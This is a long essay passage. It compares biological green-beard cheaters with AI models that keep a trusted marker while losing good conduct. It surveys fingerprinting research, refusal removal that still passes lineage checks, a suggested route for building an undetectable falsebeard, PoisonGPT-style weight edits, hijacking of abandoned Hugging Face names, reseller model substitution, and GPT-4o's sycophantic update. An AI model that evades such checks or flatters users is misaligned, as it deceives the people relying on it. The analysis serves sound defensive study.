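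Wild fruiting bodies usually consist of close relatives, so a new mutant would often be among copies of itself. Wild genomes fit this explanation. The tgrB1 and tgrC1 genes rank 15th and 34th among the amoeba's most variable genes, while rapgapB ranks 7,376th, and none of the rapgapB mutations from an earlier laboratory screen appeared in wild strains. Selection seems to remove broken copies of rapgapB because the amoeba also needs the gene for other functions. Biologists call it pleiotropy when one gene has several effects.

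Mixed groups may also be at a disadvantage because their stalks are shorter. *In the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum, shortened stalks may limit obligate cheater* (Medina, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a different cheater, which had evolved in the laboratory and could not make working fruiting bodies alone. The researchers mixed it with its cooperative ancestor in seven proportions, from no cheaters to all cheaters, and measured the stalks. On their fitted line, stalk length falls by 0.134 mm for each additional 10 percentage points of cheaters, from 1.6 mm in a group with no cheaters to 0.93 mm in a group that is half cheaters. The steady decline suggests that the cheaters do not force their partners to make up the shortfall. If they did, stalks should have kept their full length until about 80 per cent of the cells were cheaters.

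That a somewhat shorter stalk matters to the spores is an inference, because the fruit-fly experiments compared standing fruiting bodies with flattened ones, not long stalks with shorter ones. Some related species manage with stalks a fraction of a millimetre long. The cheater evolved in experiments where researchers moved the spores by hand, so a shorter stalk could not have put it at a disadvantage there.

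Some cheaters avoid the first of these disadvantages. *A new social gene in Dictyostelium discoideum, chtB* describes a mutant that cheats in mixed groups but grows, develops, sporulates and germinates normally on its own. Khare and Shaulsky (2010), in *Cheating by Exploitation of Developmental Prestalk Patterning in Dictyostelium discoideum*, found another, chtC, and noted that field surveys have shown cheaters to be abundant. Medina and colleagues report that nobody has found a wild cheater that can't make a fruiting body alone. Both can be true, because chtB and chtC can still build a stalk when they have to. If they also keep their ancestor's marker, as seems likely, they are falsebeards in mixed groups and have no obvious disadvantage when alone. The weakness of the rapgapB mutant therefore explains why that mutant isn't found in the wild, but it doesn't show that green beards are safe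 from falsebeards in general.

### Cheaters without a marker

A cheater that lacks the marker is an easier problem, because green-beard carriers can exclude it. Wu and Han (2026), in *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast*, studied gsf2, a gene for a surface protein that makes yeast cells clump together when their surroundings become acidic. Making the protein slows growth in ordinary conditions, but clumped cells survive acid better.

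Wu and Han deleted gsf2 from some cells and mixed them with an equal number of cells in which they had switched the gene on. After 36 hours, cells with the active gene made up more than 80 per cent of the clumps and less than 20 per cent of the free-floating cells. The cells without gsf2 did some harm, since they competed for resources, and a few got into the clumps and shared the protection. But when they started at about 1 per cent of the population, their share fell further under acid stress and stayed near 1 per cent without the stress.

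As Wu and Han point out, the deleted cells are cheaters but not falsebeards, because they do not have the marker. Their failure shows that the marker keeps out cells without it, but not how the yeast would fare against a cell that had the protein and somehow withheld the benefit. The same contrast exists in the amoeba, where cells without tgrC1 separate from ordinary cells early and make very few spores in a mix, but the rapgapB mutant gets in.

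### One gene for marker and help

Wu and Han argue that falsebeards of gsf2 would be hard to evolve, because a single gene supplies the marker, the recognition and the help. The biologist David Haig had proposed that a surface protein that binds to copies of itself could do all three. *Molecular Recognition by a Polymorphic Cell Surface Receptor Governs Cooperative Behaviors* describes a bacterial protein, TraA, that appears to work this way. When two cells carry compatible versions, the protein makes their outer membranes fuse, and the cells share material.

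However, a single gene is not enough to prevent falsebeards. In fire ants, workers with one version of a gene called Gp-9 kill queens whose smell reveals that they lack it. Gardner and West observe that workers do the killing while queens carry the smell, so a second gene could switch off the behaviour in workers without changing the queens' smell. In the amoeba, the marker and receptor genes sit side by side, but the help depends on other genes that act later, and removing one of them, rapgapB, produced a falsebeard. This mutant is a counterexample, at least in the laboratory, to Gardner and West's suggestion that microbes might resist decoupling because the path from gene to trait is simpler in them.

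The argument is strongest where the help is little more than the binding itself. A yeast cell that sticks to its neighbours is already part of the clump that protects them, so there is no later step for a mutation to remove.

### Markers that change with the behaviour

Even a green beard that reliably shows that its bearer gives some help may not show how much. Clune, Goldsby and colleagues showed this in *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting* (2010) using Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for space. Each program had 100 instructions, and evolution could add instructions that donated energy to a neighbour. With each donation, the giver lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50, and a program could make up to 100 donations.

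In the first green-beard version, programs donated to any neighbour that had the green-beard instruction and had used it at least once. Evolved programs made little use of this instruction. A program that gave once qualified for as much help as one that gave 100 times, so the program that gave less outcompeted the other. Clune and colleagues then raised the requirement to 25, 50 and 100 donations. In each case, average giving rose to about the required level and little or no further. Falsebeards can thus be a matter of degree, and selection reduces help to the minimum that the marker requires.

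They then changed the rule so that a program donated only to others that gave exactly as often as it did. A mutant that gave less now had a different marker, and its former partners stopped helping it. Average giving rose to nearly 100 and stayed there for thousands of generations. Kinship doesn't explain this result, because turning a donor's code into its recipient's took about 53 single-instruction changes on average, compared with about 7 when programs chose recipients by overall genetic similarity.

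The experiment shows what a perfect link between marker and behaviour would achieve, but the programmers built that link into the software. Avida counted the donations itself, so no program could display a false number. Clune and colleagues think it unlikely that any natural gene changes its marker together with how much its carrier donates and to whom.

Fission yeast may come closer than they expected. Wu and Han compared two versions of the gsf2 protein, in which one segment repeats either 16 or 34 times. Cells with the 34-repeat version survived acid less well, and in mixed cultures the 16-repeat cells gradually displaced them from the clumps. If the same change in the protein reduces both what a cell contributes and how well it sticks to its neighbours, then cells that contribute less will also be partly excluded from the clumps. This is still far from the exact matching in Avida.

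### Altruists that shift to new markers

Jansen and van Baalen, in *Altruism through beard chromodynamics* (2006), asked whether cooperation could survive when separate genes control the marker and the behaviour. In their model, beards come in many colours and individuals interact with their neighbours. Cheaters eventually appear among the altruists of one colour, and those altruists decline. Meanwhile, a mutation elsewhere gives some altruists a new colour, and they prosper until a cheater acquires it too. Cooperation survives because at any time some altruists have a colour that no cheater has yet acquired.

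Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, removed the neighbourhoods to see whether changing colours is enough. Anyone in their population can meet anyone else. Let u be the rate of mutations that change only the behaviour, and v the rate of those that change behaviour and marker together. When mutations are rare and selection is weak, cooperators outnumber defectors on average over time if

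b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

A mutation of the first kind turns a cooperator into a falsebeard, while one of the second kind can turn a defector into a cooperator with a new marker. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators have the advantage only if v is greater than u.

Separate genes make it almost impossible to change the marker and the behaviour together, because that takes two mutations in the same individual. Suppose one binary digit encodes the behaviour, ten encode the marker, and each digit mutates once in a thousand copies. Then b would have to be about 200 times c. If a single gene encodes both traits, and half of the ten digits that determine the behaviour also affect the marker, b has to be only 3 times c. Traulsen and Nowak suggest that people who learn by imitation may change both traits as easily as one. The required ratio of b to c would then be (K + 1)/(K − 1) for K markers, or 1.2 for eleven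 markers.

Jansen and van Baalen's altruists therefore survive because they live near one another. Gardner and West object that this is kin recognition rather than a green-beard effect, since neighbours who share a new colour are mostly close relatives. Kin recognition tends to reduce the variety of markers, a problem known as Crozier's paradox, and they think the model shows how mutation can restore it. Clune and colleagues also argue that altruism in the model lasts only while new groups without cheaters keep forming.

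The objection doesn't change the mathematics, but it does change what an observer can infer from a colour. A rare, local colour is good evidence that its bearers will help, because they have a recent common ancestor and cheaters have had little time to arise among them. Once the colour is old and widespread, it becomes poor evidence.

### A common cause of marker and behaviour

The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions such as sympathy make people cooperate and also show in their faces, voices and posture, which allows cooperators to find one another. Gardner and West criticised Frank's mathematical model because it includes only cooperators with one marker and defectors with another. It leaves out falsebeards, defectors with the cooperators' marker, who would take over.

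Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, defends the idea behind the model. If one emotional mechanism produces both the help and the expression, a mutation that removes the help by altering that mechanism will also alter the expression. Koliofotis calls such an expression a red beard. The body cannot easily produce it without the emotion, so it stays reliable without any special cost or punishment.

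This works for mutations that alter the shared mechanism. It fails for a mutation that acts after the two paths separate and blocks the helpful act but leaves the emotion and its expression in place. Koliofotis considers whether the brain has partly separate mechanisms for the two, and replies that they probably share some parts because evolution usually modifies existing ones. But shared parts only ensure that some mutations affect both. A single mutation that blocks only the helpful act would be enough to produce a falsebeard, and the rapgapB mutant shows that this kind of separation can happen in a much simpler organism.

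Frank's account of how the emotions evolved gives the red-beard proposal a better defence. Frank suggests that they first evolved to control impulses, by leading people to accept a loss now for a larger benefit later. Someone who lost sympathy or guilt might then do worse even without being caught cheating, much as an amoeba without rapgapB does badly alone. That would protect the marker against the loss of the whole emotion, but not against a mutation that blocked only the helpful act and left the impulse control intact. Koliofotis offers no experimental evidence on how easily helpful behaviour and impulse control can be separated in people.

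## Markers in a model's weights and behaviour

A model's weights and outputs carry traces of its origin, much as an animal's smell does. Researchers turn these traces into fingerprints, mainly so that developers can prove that someone has reused their model. Such a fingerprint should stay the same after fine-tuning. An agent choosing a partner instead needs a marker that changes when the partner's conduct changes.

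### Fingerprints from the weights

One kind of weight fingerprint compares the sizes of two models' weight tables. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measure a table's size by squaring every number in it, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Repeating this for each layer gives a profile of how table size changes through the model. The score is the correlation between two models' profiles, averaged over seven kinds of table. They call the fingerprint spectral because the sum of squares can also be written in terms of singular values, which measure how strongly a table stretches inputs in different directions.

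The score distinguishes between unrelated models, models of different sizes in one series, and models that share a parent. Models that share a parent always score close to 1. For example, the original Qwen2.5-7B was trained only to predict text, while its Instruct version was trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, the stage at which developers usually teach a model what to refuse. Yet the two models score 0.998, and they score 0.999 or higher on three older weight fingerprints.

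The earlier hypothetical model with 10,000 weights refused after small shifts in those weights. The sum of its squared weights is the same before and after the shifts, so a fingerprint based on that sum would not detect the change.

Another weight fingerprint dates from before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that a new model's random starting weights already favour some outputs over others. They fed random text to an untrained model and recorded which token (a word or part of a word) it gave the highest probability of coming next. One token came top about 58 times as often as it would by chance. With different random starting weights, it was a different token.

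This bias remains after training, though it is harder to see. To test whether two models started from the same random weights, Li and colleagues give both the same random inputs and find the internal values that are unusually high in both. They check whether those values rise and fall together from input to input more than they would in unrelated models, and count a p-value below 0.01 as a match.

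In small models trained on about 10 billion tokens, each trained model matched only its own untrained starting point, even though all the models had seen the same text in the same order. The researchers also tested five models that developers had made by training Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on between 5 million and 500 billion further tokens. All five matched Llama-2-7B. The evidence was weakest for CodeLlama, which had the most further training, at p = 0.002. Two older fingerprinting methods that compare weights failed on CodeLlama.

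The traces left by a model's initial random weights are durable, but they cannot indicate what the model learned in training, because those weights were set before it had learned anything. If two developers started from the same random weights, and one trained a model to be honest while the other trained a model to deceive, the two models' traces would probably still match.

### Fingerprints from the outputs

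People who can only send a model questions need a fingerprint based on its answers. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for things such as a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a coin flip. Most models got each question 30 times. Asked in English for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly gave 53. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

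Bruckner measured how different two models' answers were on a scale from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. For a typical question, two halves of one model's answers differed by 0.075, and the answers of two different models differed by 0.489. To test whether the answers also reveal lineage, Bruckner guessed that each model belonged to the same family as the model whose answers were most similar. The guesses were right for 59.5 per cent of 163 models, against 18.4 per cent by chance. They were right for 90 per cent of GPT models but 58 per cent of Claude and Llama models.

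Heavy further training can erase this marker. One Nemotron model from Nvidia, a documented descendant of Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama. The software that runs a model also affects its answers. When two companies served nominally the same model, their answers usually differed more than two samples from one company did. A changed fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed the model's dispositions.

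Longer answers contain more evidence of which model wrote them. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, trained a classifier to recognise which of eight models from different families had written a text. It was right 81 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase every text and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56 per cent, still well above chance, so a large part of a model's style is in its choice of words and subjects.

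They also tested distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Students still had a recognisable style of their own. The classifier distinguished student from teacher 75 per cent of the time in a Llama pair, 78 per cent in a Gemma pair and over 99 per cent in a Mistral pair. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Style at this level of detail is a marker of the individual variant and can distinguish it from its parent, but the difference may have nothing to do with whether either cooperates.

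### Why a match reveals little about conduct

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* that lineage fingerprints have to survive later training. Researchers therefore base them on features that fine-tuning does not change. But most falsebeards arise through fine-tuning. The better a fingerprint identifies a family after any kind of training, the less useful it is for detecting whether that training removed the family's good conduct.

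Bruckner's survey recorded how often each model refused to answer. Refusal rates carry some information about a model's identity, but Bruckner left them out of the fingerprint so that it would stay stable when developers changed a model's safety training.

The effect on trust follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a share q of the models using a family name are falsebeards. A fingerprint test passes a share a of the sound models and a share d of the falsebeards. Among the models that pass, the share of falsebeards is

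qd / (qd + (1 − q)a).

If a and d are equal, this is q. In the earlier example, with b = 3, c = 1 and s = 0.9, trust stops being worthwhile when q exceeds 0.63. If q is 0.7 and every descendant of the family passes the fingerprint test, q is still 0.7 after the test, and trusting the models that pass is a mistake. A test that passed 80 per cent of sound models and 20 per cent of falsebeards would lower q to 0.37 among the models that pass, and trust would be worthwhile again.

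A lineage fingerprint can still exclude unrelated models that use the family's name, which may be enough if most falsebeards are of that kind.

The argument has a limit, because researchers could apply the red-beard idea to models by building a fingerprint from a mechanism that affects conduct. If fine-tuning damaged that mechanism, the fingerprint might change too.

### A fingerprint made from refusal

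Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, made a fingerprint of this kind. They gave each model about 5,000 harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and 5,000 harmless ones. At each layer, they recorded the list of numbers that the model had computed by the last token of the request. They averaged these lists over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

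r = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

A refusal vector is an arrow of length 1 that points from harmless toward harmful. A model's fingerprint is the average of its refusal vectors over the middle layers, rescaled to length 1. Two fingerprints have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Xu and Sheng tested 76 variants from six families, and every variant was most similar to its true family. Independently trained models had similarities close to 0. The table shows how much different changes to a model affected the fingerprint.

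| Change | Similarity to the parent |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Training on another model's outputs | 0.57* |
| Removing refusals | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruning (deleting many of the weights) | 0.30* |

*Measured against a quantized copy of the parent.

The fingerprint seems to reflect the loss of refusals. Xu and Sheng tested two variants whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, and both scored well below ordinary fine-tunes. The researchers suggest treating such a drop as a sign that someone has tampered with a model's safety training.

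But other changes to a model also lower the similarity. Pruning lowers it more than tampering does, so a cut-off of 0.6 would flag the pruned model and the one trained on another model's outputs along with both tampered ones. The two tampered models descend from Llama 3, but the only Llama models among the study's listed parents are Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared them with Llama 3.1, part of the drop may come from the difference between versions.

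Both tampered models pass the fingerprint test of lineage. Xu and Sheng propose accepting any model whose similarity to a family exceeds 0.2, and both score far above that. A marketplace that used this rule to admit members of a family known for refusing harmful requests would also admit these two models, which no longer refuse them.

The similarity probably stays this high because the vector measures more than refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues found earlier that a single internal direction largely controls whether a model refuses, and people remove refusals by editing the weights to suppress that direction. A rough model assumes that the edit removes only one direction from the fingerprint. If the cosine between the fingerprint and that direction is k, the similarity between the old and new fingerprints is √(1 − k²), so a similarity of 0.47 corresponds to a k of about 0.88. Even if the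 fingerprint points mostly along the refusal direction, the remainder is enough to identify the family. It could include differences in topic and wording between harmful and harmless requests, which a model can represent whether or not it refuses.

A more carefully made falsebeard might show no drop. Xu and Sheng measure the vector at the end of the request, before the model replies. Somebody could train a variant to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones just as its parent does, but then answer both. Most of the vector could survive, because the change would affect a later step. The amoebae without rapgapB are a similar case. Xu and Sheng did not test changes designed to get around the fingerprint, and they compared vectors without counting how often each variant refuses. The relation between a variant's score and its conduct is therefore unknown, except in the two extreme cases.

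The method also needs access to the model's internal values, so an agent that meets another over the internet can't use it. It covers only one disposition, refusing harmful requests, and a model that refuses them all could still cheat its partners in a shared task.

### Telling siblings apart

Some methods do find differences between closely related models, so not all methods are insensitive to fine-tuning. But it is hard to know what the differences mean.

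Chen and colleagues developed a second measure because their first gave nearly the same score to every pair with a shared parent. The second measure compares the directions in which each model's weight tables act most strongly. For each table, they take the 256 strongest directions in each model, measure the angles between the two sets, and average the cosines for the three worst-aligned directions. They then average the scores of the three worst layers for each kind of table, and average those results over all kinds. A score of 1 means that the directions are the same in both models.

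Llama-3.1-8B and its official Instruct version score 0.814, although older methods put them at 0.997 or higher. The researchers also fine-tuned the original model on Alpaca, a public set of instructions. The score was 0.976 with a tenth of the examples and fell steadily to 0.889 with all of them. The score appears to reflect how much training a variant has had and how varied that training was, so long training on medical vocabulary could lower it more than brief training on deception.

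The training method also affects how visible a change is. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training a mathematics model on the same data. Two left visible traces in particular kinds of table. The third, direct preference optimization, trains a model to favour one answer over another, and it left the score high throughout. Developers often use this method to shape how a model treats people, so a change in disposition could be among the hardest to see.

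Modarres and colleagues looked for the smallest change that shows up in a model's writing. They trained adapters on mathematics problems and applied each at increasing strength, giving variants with weights W + αBA, where α rose in steps from 0 to 1. A classifier could distinguish a variant's writing from the original model's more easily as α increased. Variants at neighbouring steps were much harder to tell apart, and for the Llama model the classifier did little better than guessing. Somebody who compared each new version only with the previous one could therefore miss a gradual change that would be obvious in a comparison with the original.

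Ogawa and colleagues try to recover what a variant was trained on, which is closer to what a wary partner wants to know. Their method needs only the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of that task's examples, and later descendants tend to inherit the increase. For a possible parent f and a possible child m, the researchers calculate how much higher the average log-probability of each task's examples is in m than in f. If f is the true parent, one task should show a large increase and the others almost none. Their score is

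largest increase − the larger of (second-largest increase, size of the biggest decrease).

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on mathematics and then fine-tuned the result on translation. Compared with its parent, the final model might show an increase of 0.5 for translation and 0 for mathematics, which gives a score of 0.5. Compared with its grandparent, it might show increases of 0.5 for translation and 0.4 for mathematics, which gives a score of 0.1. If an observer mistook the child for the parent, translation would show a decrease of 0.5 and the score would be −0.5. The method then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

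The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models each. With the actual training examples, the method found the right parent for 74 per cent of models, compared with about 17 per cent for random guesses in a seven-model tree. With fresh examples of the same tasks, it was right for 56 per cent. When tested for training from earlier generations, it correctly detected an increase for an ancestor's task in 22 of 24 cases with the actual examples, but in only 46 per cent of cases with fresh ones, slightly worse than chance.

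This is the most promising of these methods for finding falsebeards, because some kinds of training are known to be risky. An observer could test whether a variant assigns unusually high probability to the kind of insecure code that caused emergent misalignment. A positive result would be a reason for caution, though it would not show that the variant's behaviour had changed. But Ogawa and colleagues assume that the observer has a complete list of the tasks somebody might have trained the models on. A falsebeard's maker has no reason to provide one, and if the harmful training happened a generation or two earlier, the observer would probably need the original examples to find it.

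### Markers without descent

The opposite mistake is to take unrelated models for relatives. Learning from the same text can evidently make two models look as closely related as parent and child. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 models 250 prompts that mostly tested knowledge, and compared the 20 tokens each model favoured. The average overlap was 0.48 among three models that had learned from identical data but shared no weights, 0.39 between three fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.22 between models with no documented relationship. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the first two averages were nearly equal, at 0.35 and 0.33, though each comes from only three pairs.

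Wu and colleagues also used the overlap to look for the parents of five distilled models. The right parent was always among the top two candidates, but ranked first only once. The other top candidates were mostly close relatives, so the method identifies a model's family more reliably than its exact parent.

The data that gives two models the same vocabulary may also give them some of the same habits. But such a resemblance isn't evidence of common descent, and if one developer later trains its model to be trustworthy, that doesn't make the other model trustworthy.

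A name is the easiest marker for a model to acquire without descent. If a model's training data contains many replies in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude, the model may also call itself Claude. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, four Anthropic and four DeepSeek, with some naming more than one. The study suggests that text from these companies' models makes up much of the data others use for fine-tuning. *STEMMA* (2026), which uses adversarial prompts to test whether models identify themselves consistently, also found that most wrong answers named a leading company (Anthropic, OpenAI or Google).

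In well-known cases from July 2026, GLM 5.2 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot called themselves Claude in some conversations, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes how two researchers investigated whether taking on another model's identity changes what a model will discuss. According to Antipov, telling the leading Asian models that they were Claude removed political filters. If so, a name can affect conduct as well as indicate it, but this makes it no safer as a marker, because anyone who writes the prompt can supply it.

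Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that normally tells them. The models named the right family but not the right version or size. A parent and its variant may therefore give the same answer, and a more specific answer may only repeat what the operator wrote in the prompt.

Distillation is one way a model could acquire another's name. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. This is a prediction about competitors' models, but the reasoning is plausible because a student model learns only what its examples contain. Answers about programming, for example,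 may pass on Claude's skill and way of talking but include few examples of what Claude refuses to do.

A model that gives the wrong name for itself was not necessarily distilled on purpose, since the web is full of text that chatbots wrote. A partner that sees only its replies can't compare weights to check the model's descent, and would have to rely on output fingerprints, which distillation may also have changed.

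## Names and credentials that stay the same when the model changes

Fingerprints come from a model's weights or answers, so further training can disturb them. But a person or company assigns a model's name, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. Most other labels and credentials that people use to choose a model or admit an agent work the same way.

| Marker | What it identifies | How the model behind it can change |
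|---|---|---|
| Product name | A service or product line | The developer releases an update under the same name |
| Repository name | A folder on a website such as Hugging Face | The owner uploads new files, or somebody else acquires the name |
| API model name | An entry in a provider's list of models | The provider points the entry to another version |
| Access key | An account and its permissions | The account holder uses the key with a different model |
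| Agent identifier | A running program or its operator | The operator replaces the model inside the program |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another, and an endpoint is the address that receives them. An access key is a secret string that shows which account a request comes from. If a company builds a purchasing agent on one model and later switches to a cheaper variant, the agent can keep its key, so shops will see the same customer as before.

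### Updates under the same name

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year, all under the same name. The update of April 24 and 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to the reward signals used in training. Training makes answers that score highly on these signals more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because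 people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version and, because it expected the change to be subtle, did not proactively announce it.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. Nobody had set out to exploit the name, but users who relied on GPT-4o for candid advice could not tell from the name that the model's disposition had changed.

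The model names that programmers use can also come to refer to different versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, distinguish an alias, which a provider can point to newer versions, from a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version. The alias deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine developers in their survey offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published a list showing which snapshot each alias currently pointed to.

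A model can behave differently in different places under the same name, even at the same time. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested each version in 14 conversations of 20 turns, with a language model playing users who held delusional or conspiratorial beliefs. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API version for evaluating what ChatGPT users get. The difference was smaller for GPT-5, which showed more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT.

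Kirgis and colleagues also tested GPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Kaplan (2026) objects in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that such studies do not state how small a change they can reliably detect, which matters because even an unchanged model's answers vary from run to run. A complete reversal is less likely than a small shift to be due to chance, but repeating the test on the first date would have shown how much two runs normally differ.

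To find out how common unannounced changes are, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of a reply. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect a name to mean one fixed set of weights.

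The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 changes may have had no effect on disposition. The survey could also have missed small weight changes that did affect disposition, because the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts, and in their laboratory tests every method they tried was poor at detecting brief training with adapters.

### Altered models under trusted names

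On Hugging Face, a model's full name is its publisher's name followed by its own, as in EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B. For their 2023 demonstration, *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited that model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which adds a simple edit of the kind described earlier, uvᵀ, to a table of weights. They then uploaded the edited model under the publisher name EleuterAI, without the "h".

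The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. This is weak evidence that such edits can escape testing in general, because ToxiGen would not be expected to cover moon landings. The edit also changed a factual answer rather than a disposition. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page included a warning that it did not come from the real EleutherAI, but did not mention the edit.

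*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker could use a model's correct name, without relying on users to overlook a misspelling. When a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name and upload a new model under the old model name. Software that requests the model by name will then download the new one.

The danger is harder to notice if the publisher transferred the model to another account before deleting its own. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so existing software keeps working and users have no reason to update it. If somebody else registers the old name and uploads a model there, the redirect stops and the same software downloads that model instead, without interruption.

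Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which both still offered models from deleted accounts. They registered the abandoned names and uploaded models with hidden code, which gave them access to the environments where the platforms ran the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that relied on names anyone could claim. After they reported the problem, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared.

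These models contained code that attacked the machines running them, and security software can look for such code. A fine-tuned copy of the original with a changed disposition would need no malicious code, so the software would not detect it.

Developers can protect themselves by requesting a particular commit, a recorded version of the files, instead of whatever is current under the name. If the name changes hands, the request should fail rather than return the new owner's model. Requesting a commit keeps the developer on the version they chose, including any bad dispositions it already had.

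### Resellers that serve a different model

Many customers reach a model through a reseller, which decides where to send their requests. The reseller can charge for an expensive model and use a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution, and uses the term even when the provider does it unintentionally. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a 2025 audit flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models because their answers did not fit the advertised model.

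In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to proprietary models without documenting where they get it, often in countries where the developers do not sell access. They identified 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, then used output fingerprints to test 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. For example, two advertised as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

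The count of 11 mismatches among 24 endpoints may overstate the problem. Four of the mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model from the same family, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting. The method's reliability is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints whose models they knew and found that it wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 per cent of the time. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found that it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, though they were comparing it with their own method. Among 24 honest endpoints, the first rate would produce less than one false alarm on average, and the second would produce seven or eight.

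Comparing performance avoids this uncertainty. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of medical examination questions correctly, while the three resellers' versions managed about 37 per cent, even though the fingerprint identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under one attack designed to get around refusals, the official model's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' about 0.68. A study that tested Gemini through these resellers would have underestimated how easily the official model produced harmful answers.

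Fang and colleagues identify a model by its answers about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it may consistently make a mistake that other models do not. In tests with 16 models, their method detected all 155 substitutions that could have benefited a reseller and raised no false alarms on the 16 honest endpoints. A later round with newer models also produced no false alarms in 28 tests.

They then tested 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. If the 44 tests on genuine endpoints were independent, the true false alarm rate is unlikely to exceed 7 per cent, or about two endpoints in 28, so most of the seven probably differed from the official service. They also compared cheaper and more expensive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on seven platforms. The method flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive one on one,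 as one would expect if some resellers were cutting costs.

A reseller can also substitute the model for only some requests. In simulations, Fang and colleagues could detect this 95 per cent of the time only if the reseller diverted enough requests. The minimum share varied with the pair of models, from 15 to 34 per cent for budget substitutes and from 22 to 55 per cent for substitutes of a similar class. *API-TAIL* (2026), which collected 143,955 responses from real endpoints, also treats partial substitution as the difficult case, because no single response can reveal it.

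If the substitute lacks the disposition the customer expects, the share of diverted requests has the same effect as q. In the earlier example where a falsebeard could do extra damage of 100, the limit on q was below 2 per cent. A reseller could divert many times that share of requests and still have a good chance of passing the audit.

### Deception and ordinary maintenance

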